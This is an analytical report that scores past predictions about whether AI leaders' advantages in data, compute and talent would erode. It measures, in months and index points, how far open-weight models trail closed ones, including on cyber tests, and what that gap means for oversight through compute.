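# Did the AI leaders' advantages erode? Past predictions about data, compute and talent, and what they imply for oversight through compute

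## What was predicted, and how a prediction can be scored

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of examples to produce text and, increasingly, software and actions on a computer. The American company OpenAI made the technology widely known when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. Since the late 2010s, investors, engineers, economists and regulators have argued over whether they can stay ahead. The argument focuses on three things that the leaders have in quantity and others find hard to get: data, computing power (or "compute") and skilled people.

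Predictions differed on whether the leaders' advantages would last. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) examined research that used compute as a substitute for collected data, which would weaken companies whose strength lay in owning the data. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition behind the best models. Investors call an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy or buy a "moat". *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) explained Buffett's image of a good business as a castle that needs something around it to keep challengers out.

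### Why data, compute and talent looked like protection

In a 2023 post, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, described how data could favor established AI companies. These companies have gathered data from their users for years, especially where they own a large platform, and have built their own tools for collecting more. In healthcare or finance, where regulation is tighter, newcomers may struggle to find substitute data. A model with many users also gives its developer more interactions to learn from, which can improve the model and attract more users.

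Compute protects its owners mainly through cost. Training a model is a large fixed expense, while each further answer costs little. If training costs F, each answer costs c and the developer sells q answers, the average cost of an answer is F/q + c. With invented figures of $100 million for training and one cent per answer, a developer that sells a billion answers pays 11 cents for each, and one that sells a hundred billion pays 1.1 cents. Vipra and Korinek rested much of their case on this economy of scale. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a human rights study of the subject, also describes a loop in which better models attract customers, and the revenue from those customers pays for the next round of data centres. A newcomer can rent compute, but the FTC staff noted that only a handful of cloud companies offered it, and that some of them were rationing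 the chips in 2023.

Talent is scarce because few people have the skills to build a large model. Models also go out of date quickly, so the people a company can hire and keep affect the speed and direction of its progress. The FTC staff worried that powerful employers would keep such people from leaving, for instance with contracts that forbid them to join a competitor. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, listed the same inputs and added a fourth, capital, which pays for the other three.

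### How developers make a large language model

A model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives useful outputs.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network a passage with its continuation hidden, and the network assigns probabilities to what might come next. The FTC staff's example was "the family brought their pet goat to the", where "park", "vet" and "farm" are all plausible. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment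 by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge but is not yet a good assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as model answers written by people. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check on whether the answer is correct or the program runs. Developers have used reinforcement learning with automatic checks to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models need extra compute both in training and each time someone uses them.

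AI development uses data, compute and talent differently at each stage. Pretraining needs large amounts of data, much of it from the public web, while post-training needs smaller amounts of more expensive data, such as expert demonstrations and human ratings. Compute matters most in pretraining, but developers also use it for reinforcement learning, serving users and running experiments. Talent matters throughout, since somebody must decide what to filter out of the data and which experimental results justify a full-size training run. A developer can therefore lose an advantage at one stage and keep it at another. For example, a small company can fine-tune a base model cheaply, but only if another developer has paid to pretrain it and made it available.

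Compute is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 127 years for that, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need between four and five days. "Training compute" means the total spent on producing one model. "R&D compute" also includes all the experiments that never become a product, which according to Epoch AI use most of the compute that AI developers buy. A follower may come close to a leader in training compute and remain far behind in R&D compute.

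### Open models, closed models and lag

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service or chosen partners. Older texts often call open-weight models "open-source", though their licences may carry conditions. Meta's Llama 2 was free for most commercial uses, as the CMA pointed out, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed a further licence.

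The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. Lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level and a follower reaching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses this measure to track the gap between downloadable models and the best closed ones. Measuring lag requires a scale, which may be a single benchmark (a standard test) or an index that combines many, and different scales can give different lags for the same two models. Release dates add further uncertainty, because a developer may have a stronger model that it has not released.

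The lag of open-weight models also depends partly on which developers choose to publish their weights, since a leader may publish and a follower may not. That choice reflects business considerations as much as technical limits.

### Four meanings of "the advantage eroded"

When somebody predicts that the leaders' advantage will erode, the words can refer to any of four events, and each calls for its own evidence:

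1. Ownership: did the input itself (the data, the chips, the skilled people) spread to more holders?
2. Catch-up: did others reach a level of capability that the leaders had already reached, and how soon?
3. Lead: did an outsider build the most capable model?
4. Customers: did the leaders lose the people who pay them?

In an invented example, a company called Northfield has the best model in the world in January 2031. The model scores 100 on some agreed scale and improves by one point a month. In September a rival, Harbour, releases an open-weight model that scores 100, when Northfield's scores 108. Over the year Northfield's share of the world's AI chips has grown from 30% to 40%. But half of its customers never needed a score above 100, and they move to cheap services that run Harbour's model.

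Ownership of compute has become more concentrated. Competitors caught up with Northfield's January model in eight months, and Northfield has lost half its customers, but nobody has overtaken it. An investor would be right to say that Northfield's moat is gone, but an official who wants to inspect the world's most capable model still has only one company to deal with.

Regulators have three reasons to ask who owns the compute. Competition authorities fear that a few firms could use their control of chips and cloud services against rivals, and in a later statement the CMA said it had become markedly more concerned about companies that were strong in compute, data and talent at once. Researchers without industrial-scale compute may also be unable to reproduce or challenge what developers say about their best models, which *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* treats as a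 problem of scientific freedom. Finally, some safety rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, and these rules are easier to enforce while few developers can reach that number.

### Catching up and overtaking

The second and third questions are the easiest to confuse. A catch-up claim is a prediction that others will reach a level the leaders have already reached, while an overtaking claim is that others will match or pass the leaders at the frontier, which keeps moving.

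Suppose Harbour stays exactly eight months behind Northfield. If N(t) is Northfield's score in month t, Harbour's score is N(t − 8). When Northfield gains one point a month, the gap stays at eight points. Harbour reaches each level eight months after Northfield does, so catch-up claims keep coming true but overtaking claims never do. If Northfield speeds up to two points a month and Harbour stays eight months behind, the gap grows to sixteen points even though the lag has not changed.

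Epoch AI made the same distinction when it asked how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete. It said they could find better methods faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Only the first can put a follower ahead by itself, because the other two depend on something a leader has already built. Copying can still help indirectly, because a developer that is already close behind needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead. Epoch AI added that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders, a condition that predictions of erosion often leave out. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

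### The scoring rule

The team behind the annual State of AI Report, a review of the field, publishes forecasts with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and grades them a year later. Few predictions about the AI leaders' advantages came in so convenient a form, so whoever scores them has to fill in the same particulars for each:

- who made the prediction;
- when;
- by what date it should have come true;
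- what would count as true, and under which of the four questions;
- the verdict: right, partly right, wrong, not yet due, or too vague to score.

"Partly right" needs a definition, or every near miss could be scored that way. The State of AI Report team uses its equivalent only for a forecast that had the right direction but failed a specific condition: the event was larger or smaller than predicted, the trend appeared at a different company, or the figure came close to the threshold without crossing it. "Not yet due" covers forecasts with deadlines after December 2026.

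"Too vague to score" is a separate verdict from right and wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gave the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The date that counts as fulfilling it depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Muehlhauser allowed a vague prediction to be scored if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict, and that exception is sensible here too. In the invented case, "open models will rival Northfield" is too vague. "By the end of 2031 anyone will be able to download a model that scores 100" is right, and "by the end of 2031 the world's best model will be open-weight" is wrong.

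Some predictions combine several claims that have to be scored separately. The 2023 Google memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) made public in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* included claims about quality, cost and paying customers. Other predictions are ambiguous, and their score depends on how they are read. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, graded a 2024 essay that had forecast a durable advantage for secret American methods. The forecast could mean that the very best models would stay closed, or that capable AI would not spread. The writer chose the reading that a careful person would have taken in 2024, and said openly that this choice decided the grade. That is the fairest policy available, though it leaves room for dispute.

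A prediction's timing counts towards its score. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A prediction that gets only the year wrong may still be instructive, but anyone who acted on its date would have acted too soon.

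Predictions that the leaders will keep their advantage must pass the same test as predictions that they will lose it, which is difficult when a prediction has no date. An undated prediction of loss can never be proven wrong, because the loss could still happen later, while an undated prediction of lasting advantage can never be conclusively proven right. Simply counting verdicts would therefore make predictions of loss look better than they should. Both kinds should be judged by what the forecaster expected to see by a particular time, and left unscored if the wording doesn't make that clear.

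### What the scores cannot settle

The larger problem is that people remember forecasts that were bold, leaked or later looked clever, so those are the ones that get scored. Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, tried to avoid this by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The list included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose widely repeated accuracy rate is 86%. Luu checked the predictions behind that figure and got 7%. Holden Karnofsky, in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, had researchers study three famous science fiction writers, because their fame did not rest on having been right. Nobody has compiled a comparable neutral list of predictions about the AI leaders' advantages. Famous predictions are therefore over-represented, as are those with numbers, which are easier to grade than claims about strategy.

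Most of the forecasters also gave no probability. As Muehlhauser observed, being right half the time means something different for a person who claimed 90% confidence than for one who claimed 50%. The predictions also varied in difficulty. Computing technology can be expected to get cheaper, so predicting that an existing capability will do so is much safer than naming the outsider who will lead by a given year. A forecaster who made only catch-up claims could be right many times without knowing anything about who would lead.

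## How far followers trail the leaders, and the dated forecasts about that gap

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Researchers disagree about whether this lag is shrinking. They use different tests, different rules for what counts as catching up and different dates for the result, and each choice can change an estimate by months. The dated forecasts are easier to judge. Open-weight models had neither matched nor overtaken closed ones by the dates that forecasters named.

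### How to compute a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models released between May 2024 and December 2026 by counting the days back to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index, a scale from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons between old and new models.

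Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. The earliest closed model at that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. When Raschka measured again on 3 December, the lag was 93 days. It had grown because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro can therefore be accurately described as two or three months behind, depending on the date of measurement.

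The gap in points compares the two sides on a single day. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so Kimi was 31 points behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, 45 points behind the leader and level with a closed model from 177 days earlier. Unlike a gap in points, a gap in days can be compared across indices, with some care.

Raschka's lags for five large releases, each counted on the day the weights became public, were:

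| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

There is no steady trend here. Meta was almost as close to the leaders in July 2024 as Moonshot was in November 2026.

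### Why a lag is not a waiting time

All these lags are backward-looking, measuring the time since the best closed score first reached today's best open-weight score. Someone planning ahead wants to know how long it will take the best open-weight score to reach today's best closed score. Nobody can compute that today, because it depends on models that followers have yet to release. No open-weight model had scored 368 by 3 December 2026, so the wait for Fable 5.2's level could be two months or twelve. The wait will equal the present lag only if both sides keep their recent pace.

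Even in hindsight, it can be unclear how long followers took to match a leading model. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI gives it 147.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.8 in July 2025, and the difference could be measurement error. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026. The lag was therefore about three months if Qwen3 counts as a match, and about nine months if only Kimi K2.5 does.

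### Measurements of general capability

In November 2024, Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly one year. Its later estimates were much shorter. In October 2025 it compared the best closed and best open-weight ECI scores since January 2023 and found that open-weight models took an average of 3.5 months to match a closed score (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The average gap in scores was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). Epoch AI counted a statistical tie as a match. For example, it treated DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having matched OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

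For its next estimate, in May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day of the first five months of the year and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It treated the closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11.

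Epoch AI described this gap as slightly larger than the earlier one, but the two figures are weak evidence that it widened, because four months is well inside the interval around the earlier estimate and the method had changed. The 5% rule also favors followers, since a model can pass it even when it is probably worse. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the 2026 lag rose from four months to six, a bigger change than the reported increase since 2025.

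Epoch AI also compared American and Chinese models from 2023 to about the end of 2025, and found that American developers had built every model at the frontier. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI noted that this gap resembles the one between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The average is longer than the 3.5 months for open-weight models partly because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which counts as open but not as Chinese, was much closer to the frontier in 2024 than any Chinese model. The comparison between countries also used a stricter rule for ties, at one ECI point.

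The gap can also be measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open models did, a difference of 0.8 of a doubling. Mozilla estimates that closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so open models lag by 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. The lag depends on how fast the leaders improve. If closed models doubled their task length every three months, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 2.4 months.

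Some tests show longer lags. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a benchmark of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. It also tracked models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and these matched the frontier within a year. These smaller models matter to anyone worried about private use, because the largest open-weight models need far more expensive machines.

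### A cycle of jumps and catch-up

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to drawing one trend line through the whole period. They argue that a leading developer jumps ahead by finding a new technique, and others then close the gap by working out what it did, partly through distillation. Because benchmarks become less useful over time, the researchers divided the history of language models into three eras and chose tests for each. They scaled the scores on each test so that the best was 100, then averaged them.

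In the first era, from 2022 to 2024, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and a revised DeepSeek-R1 caught up with it after 8.5 months. The third era is about agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. It began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the time it takes to catch the first closed model of an era halves with each new era.

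That pattern rests on three observations, and the third depends on which model marks the start of the era. Cloutier and colleagues started it with Opus 4.5 because experts regarded that model as the first reliable agent, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on the chosen tests. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 is used instead, catch-up time still fell between the second and third eras, but by about 30% rather than half, so the rate of decline is uncertain.

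Cloutier and colleagues also reported that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around the model. They also thought developers could raise scores on public benchmarks by training on very similar tasks. If so, a follower can overtake a leader on benchmarks without being as useful.

### Private tests and cybersecurity

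Developers can train towards a benchmark only if they know what is in it. Epoch AI warned that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, which would make its own lag estimates too short. A 2026 comparison of eight private and nine public benchmarks measured how long after the first closed model an open one reached each score threshold, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

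The difference probably overstates how much the followers tailor their models to tests. People who run private benchmarks often rent open models from outside hosting companies, to keep the questions from the developer, and a faulty installation can lower the models' scores. Some of the "private" questions had also been exposed to closed developers, which could have helped the leaders cross thresholds early. Even so, a lag measured on public benchmarks is best treated as the low end of the range.

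Of the fields where the gap has been measured separately, cybersecurity has been measured most carefully. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wanted to know how long defenders have before strong hacking abilities become available without a closed developer's safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

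The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of a closed model that was released seven months before it and had not been at the frontier. AISI therefore estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It considered the network tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. AISI had also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

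Epoch AI's cyber index showed a similar gap in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on that index, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months before. AISI had cautioned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Open models came close to repeating it within the year. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and that the gap had broadly held. The steady lag did not keep defenders equally safe, because the models anyone could download had become much more skilled.

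### Why early 2025 looks both narrow and wide

In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. By other measures, the gap was near its widest only weeks earlier. Both can be true because the leaders had just made a sudden advance.

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 140.6 on the October 2025 edition of Epoch AI's ECI. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, two of the strongest open-weight models at the time, scored about 128. The gap was therefore around 12 points, compared with a long-run average of 7. DeepSeek's V3 narrowed it at the end of the month with a score of 132. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3 on a later edition of the index, within two points of a model that OpenAI released eleven days later. The gap had shrunk from almost its widest to almost its narrowest in about five weeks.

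Researchers also differ on which date to assign a lag. OpenAI opened a gap with o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek closed it on several benchmarks 130 days later with R1. A chart can plot that 130-day lag in September, when the gap opened, or in January, when it closed. The 17-benchmark comparison used the closing date, which makes January 2025 look like a low point for the lag. An estimate made in late 2024 could include only gaps that had already closed, including the one behind GPT-4, which took 14 months. That may be why Epoch AI's November 2024 estimate of the lag was so much longer than later estimates.

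The length of the gap depends on the choice of tests in this case too. In Raschka's index, R1 took 130 days (4.3 months) to match o1-preview. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues selected, R1 was still 12.1 points short, and they dated the catch-up to May 2025, which makes the gap 8.5 months.

### Models that the leaders have not released

A lag measured from a release date leaves out the time the developer had the model to itself. The lag between the finished models is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model before release, minus the time the follower held its own. Cloutier and colleagues put the time between training and release at 218 days for GPT-4. They also assumed that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If Mythos was already at Fable 5's level in February, Amazon's Ergo was behind by 289 days, minus the time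 Amazon held Ergo before release, rather than by the public lag of 175 days.

The correction could lengthen or shorten the estimated gap, since followers also test their models and sometimes delay publishing the weights. But the leaders have more reasons to wait. Epoch AI listed safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding back the most capable models, and said its lag estimates might be too short as a result. Raschka gave the same warning. For someone who oversees AI development, the hidden part of the gap matters more than the average lag, because the world's most capable system may be months ahead of any model on a public chart and only its developer would know.

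### Meta's forecast and its changes of course

In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected the company's open-weight Llama models to overtake all rivals to become the industry's most advanced starting in 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends the letter as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta releases open models.

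The forecast was also a reasonable hope that month. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tie lasted until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. Meta then fell behind. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.5 on the ECI. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released almost seven months earlier, had scored 136.8, and o3, released eleven days after Maverick, scored 144.2. Google and OpenAI held the top scores at the end of 2025, so the forecast was wrong. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes four Llama models for 2023 and 2024 in its timeline of key open-weight releases, and none for 2025.

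Meta then stopped publishing the weights of its best models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which outsiders could use only through Meta's service. Epoch AI scored it at 155.1, not far below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7. Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model of the same month, scored 151.6. The average gap in that period was eight points, and publishing Muse Spark's weights could have raised the best open-weight score by more than three, so part of the lag that spring was due to Meta's decision.

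Meta kept to this decision only until August 2026, when it announced that it would publish weights again and launched a small open model called Muse Glimmer, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta to release new AI model's weights*. In October it released the much larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this as a later version of the model that Meta had kept closed in the spring. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, called it a reversal. Many developers can use the model for free, but the licence limits the commercial terms, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By December, Amazon's Ergo had taken the American open-weight lead in Raschka's comparison. Meta's return makes catch-up claims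 easier to fulfil, but it does not make the 2024 forecast correct, because that forecast was about leading.

Epoch AI made a more cautious forecast in November 2024, when it estimated the lag at one year and said it might shorten. Later estimates were shorter, so anyone who acted on the remark would have benefited. But the forecast is too vague to score, because it didn't say by how much or when the lag would shorten, and "might" is compatible with any outcome.

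### Parity on 3 December 2026

The most precise date came from a blog post, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). Around June 2026, Dborin looked at the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026, when an open-weight model would match the best closed one. Dborin nevertheless argued against the prediction in the title.

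The parity forecast was wrong. On that day Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Raschka used a different index from the same company, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, but the result does not depend on this choice. In September Mozilla had found that closed models held the top four places on the Intelligence Index itself and that the best open model was three points behind the leader. In late October Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both closed, shared the top of the ECI.

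Dborin had good reasons to doubt it in advance. Artificial Analysis publishes results on 18 separate benchmarks, and Dborin repeated the calculation for each. The average lag across all of them stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. The lag on the combined index fell largely because of coding, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most other benchmarks the lag grew moderately. A forecaster who looked at the individual benchmarks would have correctly predicted that the lag would continue.

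The line had other weaknesses. It started in mid-2024, when the index showed a large lag, and a straight line continues past zero, so a few more months would have put the followers ahead. Catch-up that depends on copying should slow as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. The halving pattern that Cloutier and colleagues describe slows in this way, with the lag shrinking but never reaching zero. The same caution applies to the task-length trends. Mozilla estimated that open models double their task length every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. Extending both rates from September 2026 would give parity about eleven months later, but on no better grounds than Dborin's line.

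### Lambert's bets

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, published a list of forecasts there called *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Lambert opens by saying that he would have expected the closed developers' lead to grow, especially from the second half of 2025, because they had far more compute for training and research, but it had not. The ECI supports this observation about the past, with an average gap of 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 in early 2026. The 17-benchmark comparison instead shows a gap that has grown since R1. On either measure, the lead has not grown as fast as the leaders' extra compute would suggest.

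Lambert nevertheless expects the American closed developers to pull clearly ahead, because reinforcement learning increasingly depends on the problems that real users bring to a product, and the closed companies have more of those users. Lambert also thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with similar benchmark scores. An earlier Lambert piece for Interconnects described open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

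The forecast is too vague to score because it has no deadline and no number for "clearly". Figures from the first months did not support it. Mozilla put the gap at five ECI points on 1 September 2026, below the average of eight from the spring, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag in November was the shortest among Raschka's five large releases. But a single new closed model can widen the gap again within a week.

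Lambert's forecasts are more specific. He expected funding trouble to hit the Chinese open-weight developers first, possibly before the end of 2026, and to affect their models' capabilities three to nine months later. He also expected American open-weight models to start regaining users from early 2027. Neither forecast is due yet. The funding forecast will be more informative because it includes a cause, an order of events and a delay. If funding runs short and the lag still hasn't grown by late 2027, Lambert's view that the race is mainly a test of economic staying power will be hard to defend.

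## Data: did exclusive data stop protecting the leaders?

Lambert expects closed developers to pull ahead partly because they have data from real users that followers lack. Investors were debating that kind of advantage years before ChatGPT. Exclusive data mattered little for the first large language models, which learned mostly from public text. Developers have since started paying for data, but followers can buy much of it too. Data from real users may be harder to copy, though the evidence on it is mixed.

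### The 2019 argument against data moats

Casado and Lauten (2019), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* that startups overestimated how well their data would protect them. They distinguished network effects from data scale effects, which founders often confused. A network effect arises when users deal with each other, so that each new user makes the product more valuable to the rest, as with telephones. A data scale effect needs no contact between users. Netflix, for example, can recommend a programme because people with similar tastes watched it, and more viewing data improves the recommendations, which attracts more customers. Casado and Lauten thought most supposed "data network effects" were really scale effects, and that these weakened as a company collected more data.

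They gave two reasons. New data becomes more expensive, because more of it repeats what the company already has. If a record costs c to collect and clean, and a share s of records contains something new, each new example costs c/s on average. If a record costs $1, to use an invented figure, a new example costs $2 when half the records contain something new and $50 when one in fifty does. New data also becomes less valuable, because the cases left to learn are rarer and learning them helps fewer customers.

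Casado and Lauten's main evidence came from a study of questions that customers put to a support chatbot. The first 20% of the effort covered about 20% of the use cases. After that, data cost more and added less, and coverage levelled off at about 40% because customers asked many of the questions only once. A competitor can therefore start with a fairly small collection of data from the web, early users or software that generates it. They knew of a startup with a handful of engineers that used generated data to beat two huge companies with decades of records.

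According to this argument, the gap shrinks because early gains take fewer resources than later ones, and the follower is still making early gains while the leader is working on later ones. But the follower will face the harder gains too, so the argument gives much better support to the claim that followers catch up than to the claim that they overtake the leader.

Casado and Lauten were writing about startups that sell to businesses, and they allowed for exceptions, such as data from sources that will deal with only one vendor. Six years later their colleagues Andrusko and Rampell (2025), in *Fruits of the Walled Garden*, advised startups to look for such data, now that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing with their own customers. Their examples included vLex, which had spent decades assembling Spanish legal records, and OpenEvidence, which licensed medical research. Both fit the exceptions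 allowed in 2019, so the firm's position had changed mainly in emphasis.

Casado and Lauten's 2019 claim is too vague to score, even for business startups. They wrote that data is "rarely a strong enough moat", which nobody can check without a count of startups and a date. They also wrote that a data advantage would almost certainly not last forever, which no evidence could refute. Their explanation of why data loses value is easier to test, and it can be applied to AI laboratories.

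### When data should protect a company

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who leads a venture studio, gave more precise conditions in the letter *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*. Data protects a company poorly if performance levels off, because a rival can raise a speech recogniser's accuracy from 90% to 91% more easily than the leader can raise it from 94% to 95%. It also protects poorly if it stays the same for years, because rivals have time to collect it. It protects well if rare cases make up much of the work, as in web search, or if the world changes so fast that a company needs a constant supply. Ng made no forecast, but these conditions help explain why some kinds of data protected the AI leaders less than others.

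Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, expected data to decide which country led. According to Chandler's *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018), Lee predicted in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that China would overtake the United States within a decade. In a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee estimated that Chinese companies had three to four times as many users as American ones and three to four times as much data on each user, which together gave them roughly a tenfold advantage. He thought AI had entered a period in which competent engineers with more data would beat brilliant researchers with less.

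Lee's prediction assumed no new breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. If one came, Lee expected the United States to lead. Large language models were arguably such a breakthrough. Lee had described deep learning as a tool for one narrow task at a time, trained on data about that task, whereas a language model learns many tasks from general text. Records of bicycle rides and mobile payments are of little use for training such a model. Roach (2023) argued that language models benefit from a free flow of ideas, which censorship restricts. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* points out that most scientific and web text is in English.

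The ten-year forecast is not due until 2028. NYU Tandon reported a shorter-term forecast that China "could" move ahead in business AI in as few as two years, but it is too vague to score. Lee's reasoning about data has already failed for language models. American developers kept the lead, and the Chinese companies that came closest, DeepSeek and Moonshot, do not own the country's big shopping and payment platforms. In 2023 Lee still called data "the new oil" (Evdaimon, 2023). After DeepSeek's success, The Standard reported that Lee put the gap at about three months in some core technologies and credited better algorithms. By October 2025, according to VentureBeat, Lee expected China to dominate consumer applications and robotics, and the United States to keep its lead in research and business use.

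### Public text, then restrictions

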